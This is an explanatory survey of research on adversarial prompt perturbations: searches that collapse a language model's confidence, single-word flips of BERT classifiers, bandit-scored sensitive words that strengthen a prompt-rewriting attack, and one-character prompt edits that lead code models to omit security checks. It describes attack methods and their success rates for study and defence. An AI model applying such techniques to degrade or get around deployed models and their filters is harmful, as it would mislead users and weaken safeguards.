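# Automated search for prompts that collapse a language model's confidence, and what the results say about deployment risk

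## What confidence is and what a search for damaging prompts looks for

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, and software builds the reply by picking tokens one after another. The wording of the prompt affects those probabilities, sometimes through details a human reader would overlook. Researchers have written programs that search for such details automatically. These programs start from an ordinary prompt, try many small edits, and keep the ones that make the model unsure, unstable or wrong.

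Some of these programs try to lower the model's confidence, meaning how strongly it favours the answer it gives. People and software use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or pass the case to someone who can check it. A confidence collapse is a large fall in confidence after a small edit to the prompt, whether or not the answer changes. How much we can learn from a collapse about a model in use depends a good deal on which kind of confidence fell and how much searching the program needed to find the edit.

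### Reading a model's confidence

There are three common ways to estimate a model's confidence as a number. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, sorts 27 estimation methods into the same three groups.

One way to measure confidence is to read the output probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of each option's letter. Free-text answers run over several tokens, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. They also found that measured confidence depends heavily on the text before the answer. Using five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they held each answer fixed and changed only the context in which they read its probability. Average confidence was 0.149 after the bare question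 and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Two probability readings are therefore comparable only if they were measured in the same way.

A model can also be asked to state its confidence, for example by writing "80%" next to its answer. This is called verbalized confidence. It requires only text output, which is useful because many commercial models do not expose token probabilities, as *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes. However, the stated numbers are often poorly calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. Stated confidence can also match accuracy over many questions without reflecting what the model computed for a particular question, according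 to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026).

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with random sampling switched on, and measure how often the most common answer appears. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so the score is 0.6. Answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", have to count as the same answer. Ten samples also require ten calls to the model.

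A study's label for its confidence score can be misleading about which of these measures it used. For example, the "self-consistency" score in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is the average verbalized confidence among the samples that agree with the majority answer, not the share of samples that gave that answer.

### Calibration and stability

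A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

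Calibration describes a set of answers as a whole, so a well-calibrated model can still give poor confidence estimates for many individual answers. Lin and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Calibration also doesn't rule out a collapse in confidence on an edited prompt. Other errors in the same bin can cancel the errors the edit introduces, or the test set may not contain the edited prompt.

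Stability, a separate property, is the degree to which a model's answer and confidence stay the same when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) define stability of confidence formally, under the name "robustness". They require that the confidence in a given answer differ by at most a small ε between any two equivalent prompts. Confidence that never changes would meet this requirement, so they also require it to differ between answers with different meanings. They simulated an estimator that failed this second requirement because it used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. Its calibration error was still only 0.01, and it scored 0.83 on a standard measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

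When an edit changes the answer itself, that is a flip. A flip can go from right to wrong or the other way.

### The search as an optimisation problem

A perturbation is any change made to a prompt, such as replacing a word, adding a typo or reordering details. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, write the search for a damaging one as a constrained minimisation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

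minimise C(x′) over all edited prompts x′ with Sim(x, x′) > τ

Here x is the original prompt, C is the confidence the model states, Sim is a similarity score, and τ is the threshold an edit must clear to count as preserving the meaning. A search for indecision replaces the first part with "maximise H(x′)", where H is the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. Neither objective depends on whether the answer is correct. Obadinma and Zhu target confidence and then check whether the answers change as a result.

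The approach comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They became well known in computer vision, where the alterations can be invisible. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) credits Papernot and colleagues with bringing the idea to text in 2016. Readers can always see a changed word, so researchers working on text instead required that an edit preserve the meaning. By 2020 there were many such methods, and the software toolkit *TextAttack* (2020) split them into interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of generating edits, and a search method. The targets in those years were mostly classifiers, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label.

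### What the score rewards

The table shows invented probabilities for a four-option question whose correct answer is A. It covers the original prompt and two versions of it, each with one word swapped.

| | Original prompt | Swap that collapses confidence | Swap that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
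| Lead of the top option | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.84 | 1.80 | 0.84 |

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 2 bits when four options are equally likely. In the middle column the model still picks A, so a user who sees only the letter would notice no change. But A's lead has dropped from 0.78 to 0.05, and the entropy has risen from 0.84 to 1.80 bits, close to the maximum. If the system samples its replies from these probabilities, it picks A 40% of the time instead of 85%.

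The right-hand column shows a different failure, in which the model picks B, wrongly, with exactly the confidence it used to have in A. A search that maximises entropy would discard this edit as having no effect, but a search with the older objective would rank it above the collapse. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) scores an edit as one minus the probability of the correct answer, which gives 0.15 for the original prompt, 0.60 for the collapse and 0.93 for the flip. A system that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would catch the collapse but miss the flip.

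### Which edits are allowed

Yoo and colleagues note that if a prompt has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are (T+1)^W − 1 ways to change it. For 20 words with 5 substitutes each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion prompts. Only 100 of these change exactly one word, which is few enough to try all of them.

The choice of substitute words can affect a search's success more than anything about the model. Yoo and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify Yelp reviews, then attacked it. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct examples for which a search finds at least one edit that makes the model wrong. A simple greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of these reviews when it used substitutes from a word-similarity space and a strict similarity check. The same search on the same model succeeded on 93.2% when it used substitutes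 from HowNet, a lexical database, and one check fewer.

Looser sets of edits succeed more often partly because they include edits that change the meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 word replacements made by one popular attack and found that only 20.2% were synonyms in the relevant sense. The attack can, for example, replace "recommend" with "urge" in a review that says "I highly recommend it". Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge the swaps made by four attacks on BERT. For the best of the four, the workers agreed that the meaning had survived in 24% of the swaps they saw in context. An attack usually swaps several words and is valid only if every swap is acceptable, so Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96 to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid. That estimate assumes the swaps are independent,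 and it would be lower for attacks that change only one word.

Another problem with searches that target confidence is that lower confidence is sometimes correct. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", where the answer depends on which championship is meant. If a search replaced the name of a tournament in the original prompt with "championship", even a model that knew every result should become less sure. An entropy-maximising search would count this appropriate drop in confidence as damage.

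*Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) excludes such cases by defining an edit as meaning-preserving if it leaves the probabilities of the prompt's possible interpretations roughly unchanged. This definition seems right, but nobody can observe those probabilities, so searches use similarity scores and other models as judges instead.

The model's own uncertainty does not settle the matter either, because ambiguity and ignorance can produce the same spread of answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a question about how many levels a game has, which has two valid answers, 256 (the total) and 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising). An error predictor that relied on the spread of sampled answers put the chance of a mistake at 73.8%. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), however,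 finds that models often settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it with low measured uncertainty. Hiremath and Hiremath call this "ambiguity collapse", which is nearly the reverse of a confidence collapse. When a model does this, an edit that reveals the uncertainty is arguably an improvement.

Checks that a rewritten prompt keeps its meaning have improved since the BERT years. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions about protecting living things, used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rewrite 285 prompts and had two other models judge each rewrite independently. Both accepted 262 of them, and the authors read 50 and found no change of meaning. But those rewrites weren't selected for their effect. A search looks for edits with a large effect, and edits that subtly change the meaning are among the most likely to have one. If a filter wrongly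 passes 1% of 1,000 candidates, ten bad edits remain, and one is enough to give a misleading result.

### Query budget and access

Each edit the program tries requires at least one call to the model, and the query budget caps the number of calls. With more calls, the program finds more failures, but with steeply diminishing returns. In the strict setting on Yelp, Yoo and colleagues got a 47.2% success rate from the search that used the most queries, an average of 20,279 per review, against 39.5% from the greedy search with 810. A baseline that went through the words in random order succeeded on 29.9% with 61 queries, so much of the other searches' success didn't require a clever search. A report of a damaging prompt means little unless it includes the number of prompts the program tried first.

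The number of queries a search needs depends on the researcher's access to the model. With white-box access, the researcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word without testing the words one at a time. Yoo and colleagues needed 55 queries per review when they ranked words by gradient and 187 when they ranked them by blanking out each word in turn, with the same success rate of 33.2%. Blanking out words requires only black-box access, without weights or gradients. Some black-box interfaces return token probabilities, and others return only text. Obadinma and Zhu designed their attacks for the text-only case, so their search relies only on the confidence that the model states.

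### Average, random and worst cases

Suppose a question has 20 acceptable wordings, and the model's confidence is 0.85 on 19 of them and 0.40 on the last. Average-case testing averages over all 20 wordings and gives 0.83. Random testing samples a few, and a sample of five has a one-in-four chance of including the low-confidence one. Worst-case testing searches for the wording with the lowest confidence and gives 0.40 for the same model.

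Averages are useful for comparing models, but they can hide exceptions. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which averaging over paraphrases of an instruction gave steadier scores than using a single prompt. Xia and colleagues give a worst-case formal definition, which requires every pair of equivalent prompts to pass. The score they compute from it takes the standard deviation of confidence across prompts and averages that over questions, so a model can score well even if some pairs fail.

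An average also depends on weights. The average of 0.83 assumes that people use each of the twenty wordings equally often, which is almost certainly false for any real question. The worst case doesn't depend on weights, so it is 0.40 whether one user in twenty writes that sentence or one in a billion.

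## Measuring the effect of a single word by trying every word

If only one word may change, a program can try every possible edit instead of sampling or searching. A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words allow 600,000 substitutions, which a small classifier can process in minutes. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues ran this exhaustive test on BERT classifiers in *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024; journal version July 2025). The models date from 2018 and 2019 and can only assign labels to texts, so their error rates don't carry over to current chatbots. The way of counting does carry over, because it separates how often a random word does damage from whether any damaging word exists.

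The project first examined three existing attacks that can change any number of words. Many of the edits that fooled a classifier changed only one word, including 66% of those made by an attack called CLARE on film reviews. Some words also recurred, such as "online", which repeatedly made the classifier label business stories as technology news when it was inserted into them. Such a word matters if a company relies on the classifier. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) gives the example of a bank that uses a classifier to stop its chatbot from giving financial advice.

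### The table of flips

Xu and colleagues start with the sentences the classifier labels correctly. They set up a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each word in the vocabulary. To fill a cell, they replace one word of the sentence at a time with the column's word, trying every position. The cell is 1 if the classifier mislabels at least one of these versions, and 0 otherwise.

The single-word flip capability of a word, written κ, is the share of 1s in its column. The single-word robustness of the classifier, written ρ, is the share of 0s in the whole table. Here is an invented table with three sentences and four words:

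| | "online" | "market" | "blue" | "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| κ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the twelve cells are 0, so ρ is 75%. The average of the four κ values is 1/4, and 1 − 1/4 is also 75%. Xu and colleagues prove that the two always agree. Write A(i, j) for the cell of sentence i and word j, with n sentences and V words. Then κ for word j is the sum of A(i, j) over all sentences, divided by n. Averaging κ over the words means adding up the columns and dividing by V, which gives the sum of all cells divided by n × V. That is the share of 1s in the table, and ρ is the share of 0s, so

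ρ = 1 − (average κ)

However, every row in the toy table contains a 1, so an attacker who can choose the word can flip all three sentences. The attack success rate is therefore 100%, while ρ is 75%. The gap can be far wider with a real vocabulary. If exactly one word out of 30,000 flipped each sentence, ρ would be above 99.99% and the attack success rate would still be 100%. The two differ because ρ is an average-case measure, taken over all words, while the attack success rate is a worst-case measure that depends on the most damaging word for each sentence.

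Even ρ is partly a worst-case measure, because a cell is 1 if the word works in any position. A longer sentence therefore gives each word more chances to work.

### A shortcut using gradients

Filling in the whole table takes a lot of computation. The news stories in one of the datasets average 43 words, so each allows about 1.3 million substitutions. Testing them took 720 seconds per story on one Nvidia V100 processor. In total, the brute-force count took 197 GPU hours for news and 115 for film reviews. Dividing each total by the time per text gives roughly 1,000 texts from each dataset.

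Xu and colleagues therefore devised a faster method, which needs white-box access. For each sentence it works as follows:

1. Replace the word in one position with BERT's mask token, a placeholder that the model learned to fill in during its original training.
2. Run the classifier on the masked sentence. Record the log probability of the correct label, and compute the gradient of that number with respect to the mask's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the mask inside the model.
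3. Use the gradient to estimate the log probability for every word in the vocabulary, as if that word stood in the masked position. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every other position.
4. Sort all the substitutions by this estimate and run the classifier on the real edited sentences, starting with the lowest. Record each flip, and stop after m failures in a row.
5. Take the words that have flipped the most other sentences with the same label. Try each in the position where its estimate is lowest, and again stop after m failures in a row.

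The estimate in step 3 is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the log probability as a straight line near the mask:

u(w) = log f(y | masked sentence) + g · (e(w) − e(mask))

Here f is the probability of the correct label y, g is the gradient, and e(w) and e(mask) are the embeddings of the word and the mask. The gradient gives the slope in each direction, and the difference between the embeddings gives the direction and distance of the move.

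Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the mask were at (0, 0), the gradient were (0.5, −1.0), and the correct label had a probability of 0.80 with the mask in place. A word at (−1, 1) has a dot product with the gradient of −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5. Adding log 0.80 (−0.22) gives −1.72, which is an estimated probability of about 0.18. With two labels, that would flip the prediction, so the program tests this word early. A word at (0.2, 0.1) has a dot product of 0, so its estimate stays at 0.80 and the program may never test it.

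Step 2 needs only one forward and one backward pass through the classifier per position, or 43 of each for an average news story. The 1.3 million estimates are simple products. They can be wrong because the real function is curved and most words are some distance from the mask. The same approximation also yields theoretical bounds on how far an edit can move an answer, but Xu and colleagues use it only to decide what to test first.

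The method gives an upper bound on ρ. The classifier confirms every recorded flip, so the table contains no false 1s. But the program enters a 0 for every word it didn't test, and some of those words would have flipped the sentence. This makes κ too low and ρ too high. If the program had stopped before finding that "market" flips sentence 3 in the toy table, it would have reported a ρ of 10/12, or 83%.

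A larger m brings the estimate closer to the brute-force figure, and with no limit on m the result is exact. With values of m from 128 to 2,048, the estimates came close to that figure in much less time. Two variants did worse in the same amount of time. One took the gradient from the original sentence without a mask, and the other tested each word only in its most promising position. The estimate can still overstate the classifier's robustness, which is the more worrying kind of error, but it can never understate it.

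### What the full count found

| BERT classifier | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word robustness (ρ) | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Average κ, from the theorem | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of texts that 95% of words can flip, at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Share that the top 0.1% of words can flip, as much as | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Success rate of the single-word attack | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Attack edits that preserved the label, according to human judges | 87% | 93% |

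A ρ of 90.9% means that, for an average news story, about 9% of the vocabulary, or some 2,700 words, can cause a wrong label. An attacker needs only one of them, and the 82.7% below ρ makes the classifier look less safe than ρ alone does.

The flips are spread across many words. In the two datasets that Xu and colleagues counted in full, a tenth of 1% of the vocabulary is about 30 words. Even if each of them flipped every text, they would account for only about 1% of the flips in news and 0.6% in film reviews. Chandler reports that this share of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all the flips in some applications, which cannot be true of these two datasets. The "almost half" probably comes from the 49.4% in the table, which is a share of the reviews, not of the flips.

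More surprisingly, nearly every word can flip at least 12.4% of film reviews. This may be partly because each substitution also removes a word. If a review is negative only because of the word "dull", replacing it with "seven" deletes the evidence, and the classifier has to guess. A wrong guess counts as a flip caused by "seven", although a human reader could not recover the right label either. Xu and colleagues do not check fluency or meaning when they fill in the table, so κ mixes the effect of the new word with the effect of losing the old one. Masking each word in turn and counting how often the label changed would show how much of κ comes from the loss.

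The average κ also isn't the chance that a random slip causes an error, because κ counts every word that flips the review in at least one position. Film reviews in this dataset average 32 words, so each word is tried in about 32 positions. A random word in a random position would flip a review somewhere between about 0.5% of the time, if each successful word worked in only one position, and 16.2% of the time, if it worked in all of them. Even that rate applies only to words drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, which isn't how people make mistakes.

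### Turning the count into an attack and a defence

The attack takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries each one in every position of a new sentence. It stops when it has 50 flips or has run out of candidates. It then scores the edits that caused flips, rewarding similarity to the original and penalising loss of fluency, and keeps the best one. Xu and colleagues count the attack as successful only if a similarity score is above 0.8, so the attack success rate includes a check on meaning that κ and ρ lack.

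An attacker needs gradients to find the 50 words but not to use them. Xu and colleagues give the example of an insider who computes the list and leaks it to people with ordinary access to the classifier.

They ran the attack on BERT and a smaller version, distilBERT, using four datasets for each. It succeeded on at least 73% of texts in all eight cases, and in four of them it beat the best attack that could change several words. On film reviews, for instance, it succeeded 93.5% of the time against BERT, compared with 90.0% for CLARE.

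Human judges thought the original label still applied to 87% of the edited news stories and 93% of the edited reviews. For CLARE and TextFooler, two attacks that can change several words, the figures were between 69% and 83%. If the judged examples are typical, about 72% of the news stories and 87% of the reviews had an edit that caused a real error. Keeping the label is an easier test than keeping the meaning, and Hauser and colleagues found that most swaps in older attacks did not preserve the meaning. A swap can change what a review says about an actor and still leave the review positive. The judges also rated fluency at only about 3.4 to 3.5 out of 5.

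To defend the classifiers, Xu and colleagues continued training them on edited and unedited sentences with the correct labels. For half of each batch, they used gradients to pick the substitution most likely to cause an error. The other half mixed unedited sentences, random substitutions, and substitutions using words that are much more common under other labels.

The defence lowered the attack success rate by an average of 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for distilBERT across the four datasets, usually while reducing accuracy on ordinary text by less than a point. It worked best for BERT on news, where the rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7%. In the worst case, distilBERT on film reviews, the rate rose slightly from 73.2% to 73.4%, while two alternative defences raised it to 92.2% and 88.8%.

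That failure shows how misleading ρ can be on its own. The defence raised distilBERT's ρ on film reviews from 85.6% to 99.8% for sentences in the training set. On test sentences, ρ rose only from 72.7% to 79.6%, and the attack worked as often as before.

Other defences work on the incoming text and leave the classifier unchanged. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, describes a method that uses gradients to find the key words in a text and a language model to replace them. Tuck and Verma's *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* masks the most important words and detects tampering from the resulting changes in the model's internal representation.

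### Scoring words without labels or gradients

The count above needs correct labels, and the shortcut also needs the model's weights. *SMAB* (Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues, 2025) estimates the influence of words without labels or weights. It builds on Hahn and colleagues (2021), who define sensitivity as the number of non-overlapping parts of a text that can each change the output when edited alone. Computing this exactly takes time exponential in the text's length, so *SMAB* looks at one word at a time and treats the choice of word as a multi-armed bandit problem.

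The name comes from slot machines. A gambler with a limited number of pulls has to divide them between machines that have paid well so far and machines they have barely tried. Here each word in the dataset is a machine, and replacing the word counts as a win if it changes the classifier's label.

In each round, the program draws a score for every word from a probability distribution and picks the word with the highest score. A second language model then replaces that word in every sentence that contains it with words that fit the context, trying up to ten replacements per sentence. The program sends the edited sentences to the target classifier and compares each label with the one the classifier gave before the edit, whether or not that original label was correct.

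A word's local sensitivity in a sentence is based on the share of replacements that flip the sentence's label. Each round combines the local sensitivity in a randomly chosen sentence, weighted 0.9, with the highest local sensitivity found, weighted 0.1. The result updates a running average called the word's global sensitivity. As Pandey and colleagues describe the update, any result above zero counts as 1. If a word has come up four times and its global sensitivity is 0.50, a fifth round that finds a flip raises it to (4 × 0.50 + 1)/5 = 0.60. Global sensitivity therefore reflects how often a round found at least one flip, not how many sentences flipped, and a common word has more chances to register a flip.

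Global sensitivity measures how often the label changes when someone removes a word, whereas κ measures how much damage the word does when an attacker inserts it.

Pandey and colleagues checked their scores on about 35,000 airline tweets built from templates, in which some words should affect the sentiment and others should not. In tweets where only a place or a name varied, "Newark" scored 0.04 and "Jeremy" 0.09. "Exceptional" scored 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76. These high scores don't necessarily indicate a fault, because the replacements only have to fit the context. "Exceptional" could become "terrible", which should change the label.

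The user name @MZ0ql9 scored 0.93, which is much harder to defend, since a user name should not affect whether a tweet is classed as a complaint. Neither the score nor κ can show whether a word's influence is justified.

The scores can also be used to guess a model's accuracy where labelled data are scarce. Pandey and colleagues compared the spread of sensitivity scores in other languages with the spread in English. The classifier's accuracy tended to be lower where the difference was larger, with a correlation of −0.75 for hate speech and −0.91 for a reasoning task. Each correlation is based on fewer than ten languages, so it could easily change with more data.

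Pandey and colleagues then moved from classifiers to generative models. They started with PromptAttack, an existing method in which a researcher asks a language model to rewrite a sentence so that the same model will misjudge its sentiment. To this they added instructions that named the two most sensitive words. The table compares the best older instruction with the best of their three new ones.

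| Target model | Best older instruction | Best new instruction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.48% | 52.06% | 15.58 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.20% | 61.69% | 1.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.70% | 37.16% | 0.46 |

The abstract gives only the gain on GPT-3.5, and that number is the best of 18 combinations. Pandey and colleagues computed word scores with six models and tried three instructions with each. All 18 beat the older instructions, but the smallest gain was 0.84 points. The first preprint, *SMAB* (2025), reported a 13.61% improvement, which matches the result with word scores from Llama-2-13B. The abstract's higher number came from Qwen-2.5-7B scores. Scores computed on GPT-3.5 itself gave a gain of only 9.58 points, which is odd if the method works by finding weaknesses specific to the target.

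In a separate experiment, Pandey and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model to fool a distilBERT classifier of film reviews, with a reward based on word sensitivity. The best version had an attack success rate of 93.03%, but two of the researchers read a sample of its successful outputs and accepted only 26% as genuine adversarial examples. That version had learned to add endings such as "but it's true" to the reviews.

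The attacks in the paper were only on sentiment classification, and none involved a safety filter in a working product. Promptfoo's *Word Sensitivity Attack Boost*, an entry in a catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities, nevertheless lists "Safety Bypass" among the method's effects and says it lets attackers get around content filters in deployed models. Promptfoo does note that it has no record of an independent reproduction.

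### Single-character edits that make code insecure

A generative model can write thousands of different answers to the same request, so it has no fixed set of labels to flip. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, avoid this problem by running the code the model writes. They used the CWEval benchmark, where each programming task has one test for whether the code works and another for whether it contains a particular security weakness. Each answer therefore has two yes-or-no results, and a flip is a change in either.

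The experiment, published in May 2026, is close to an exhaustive test by position. For every token in a prompt, the researchers made 18 edited versions of the prompt. Six replaced one character of the token with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six replaced the whole token with one of the ten tokens most similar to it. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore has 1,800 edited versions. The 108 tasks, which cover C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, produced roughly 215,000 prompts for a single model.

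The three main models were CodeLlama (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion). On the original prompts, the share of answers that were both working and secure ranged from only 10.0% for CodeLlama in C to 56.0% for Qwen3-Coder in Python, so an edit could improve the results as well as worsen them.

The models ran at temperature 0, so they always output the most probable next token. To check that the results were repeatable, Sternfeld and colleagues generated three answers to each original prompt and found a difference in only 2 of 324 cases. Changes after an edit were therefore very unlikely to be random variation.

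Edits changed the outcome for a large fraction of tasks and did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder was the most robust. Sternfeld and colleagues plot flip rates by model and language but give no overall rate, which would be hard to interpret because the pattern differs between languages. In Python, many tasks had some edit that changed the result, but only a small fraction of the edits to each task did so. In Go, fewer tasks were sensitive, but their results flipped often.

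The main measure of breadth counts a task as affected if at least ten edits change its result. For a 100-token prompt, that is 0.6% of the edits, so a task can count as affected even if more than 99% of the edits make no difference. Raising the threshold to 50 edits, or about 2.8%, reduced the number of tasks with changes that affected security but not functionality, since it is harder to make a program insecure while keeping it working than to break it.

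In one example, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a Python function that extracts an archive into a folder. With the original prompt, the model included a check that no file in the archive could end up outside that folder. When Sternfeld and colleagues changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description of what the function returns, the model left the check out, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer.

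In another example, they changed "path" to "LotY" in a request to Qwen3-Coder for a C++ function that lists a directory's contents. The original answer passed the directory name to the listing program as a separate argument. The new answer pasted the name into a shell command, so anyone who could choose the name could run their own commands.

Some edits made code safer. In a Python task to build a web address from a user's ID, damaging either mention of "user ID" in the description usually led Qwen3-Coder to add a check it had left out. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on patterns from its training when a key part of the prompt is damaged. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

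The harmful edits were most common around the middle of the prompt, where the task description usually is. At most sensitive positions, only a few of the 18 edits had an effect, so the exact replacement mattered. The few positions where nearly all 18 had an effect tended to hold important tokens, such as the values in worked examples, and any edit there may have removed information that the model needed.

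We can infer little about a model's confidence from a flip at temperature 0. If two continuations have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of 0.02 is enough to change the output, and everything after it can then differ. The study measured the final code, not the output probabilities, so we can't tell whether the models were nearly undecided or the edits changed the probabilities a lot.

Sternfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature 0.8, sampling ten answers to each original and edited prompt. They counted an edit only if the pass rates differed significantly after correcting for the large number of comparisons. The results were similar overall. The main results are therefore unlikely to come only from near-ties at temperature 0, because a shift of 0.02 in one probability would rarely produce a significant difference in ten answers.

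Two further models gave broadly similar results. gpt-oss (120 billion parameters) tended to be more vulnerable to edits than Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion). The smaller model may have had fewer security flips partly because it wrote secure code less often in some languages, which left fewer secure answers for an edit to spoil. All five models are from 2025 or earlier. Sternfeld and colleagues could not test leading commercial models because of the cost and because part of the study needed access to the models' internal states.

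In that part, they trained small classifiers called probes to predict whether the model's code would both work and be secure. The probes used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code. They were trained only on tasks where at least 10% of the edits changed the result. The probes scored about 0.70 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The probes did better on weaknesses where the code has to check or clean its input, such as the missing check on the archive (0.753), than on those where security depends on a single choice, such as the encryption method (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into these two groups by hand. They think the model determines the overall structure of the code early but determines such single choices only when it reaches the relevant token. They propose testing this explanation with probes that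 read the model's state while it is writing.

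## Theory of why a small edit can move an answer

Sternfeld and colleagues could partly predict from a model's internal state whether its code would be secure. Several theories from 2026 also start from that state. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. The final token's hidden state in the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token. An edit to the prompt changes the hidden states, so a theory of sensitivity has to explain how much they change and how much that change affects the answer.

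Most of these theories give upper bounds, which are limits that the true value can't exceed. A bound is tight if the true value comes close to it. A loose bound can be correct but of little use. For example, if an edit can lower a model's confidence by at most 90 points but usually lowers it by 1, the bound doesn't help anyone predict what a typo will do.

### How far an edit moves the hidden state

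Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare two prompts with the same meaning. They pick a possible next token y, usually the letter of the correct option, and ask how much its log probability differs between the two prompts. Like Xu and colleagues in their word-swap estimate, they approximate the model by a straight line:

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

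Here π is the model's probability, h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states for the two prompts, and g is the gradient at h₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The limit is high if the answer is sensitive to the hidden state or if the two hidden states are far apart.

Multiplying lengths ignores direction, which can make the limit much too high. For example, a gradient of (0.5, −1.0) has length 1.12. If an edit moves the hidden state by (−1, 1), the limit is 1.58, close to the straight-line change of 1.50. If an edit moves it by (0.2, 0.1), the limit is 0.25 but the straight-line change is zero. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and two random directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular. The limit should therefore often be much too high,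 unless edits tend to push the hidden state along the gradient.

The straight-line approximation also requires the two hidden states to be close together. Liu and Chu assume they are because the prompts are close in meaning, but in their own measurements of Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of same-meaning prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Over that distance, the curvature that the approximation ignores could make the true change exceed the supposed limit.

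Liu and Chu attribute prompt sensitivity to this growing distance between same-meaning prompts. For comparison, they trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on small pictures in ten categories. Pictures of the same category moved closer together through most of the network, then spread out again in the final stage. Language models don't cluster same-meaning prompts this way, so Liu and Chu conclude that these models have to learn each wording separately.

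The distances for pictures and prompts aren't directly comparable. The picture vectors were all scaled to length 1, so no distance between them could exceed 2. The prompt vectors can't have been scaled this way, since the reported distances are about 70. Part of the growth in distance between prompts may come from hidden states getting longer in later layers, which would move any two prompts farther apart.

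To test whether the distance matters, they ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of a same-meaning prompt, and let the model finish. They then compared the result with an ordinary run of the second prompt. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced it to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

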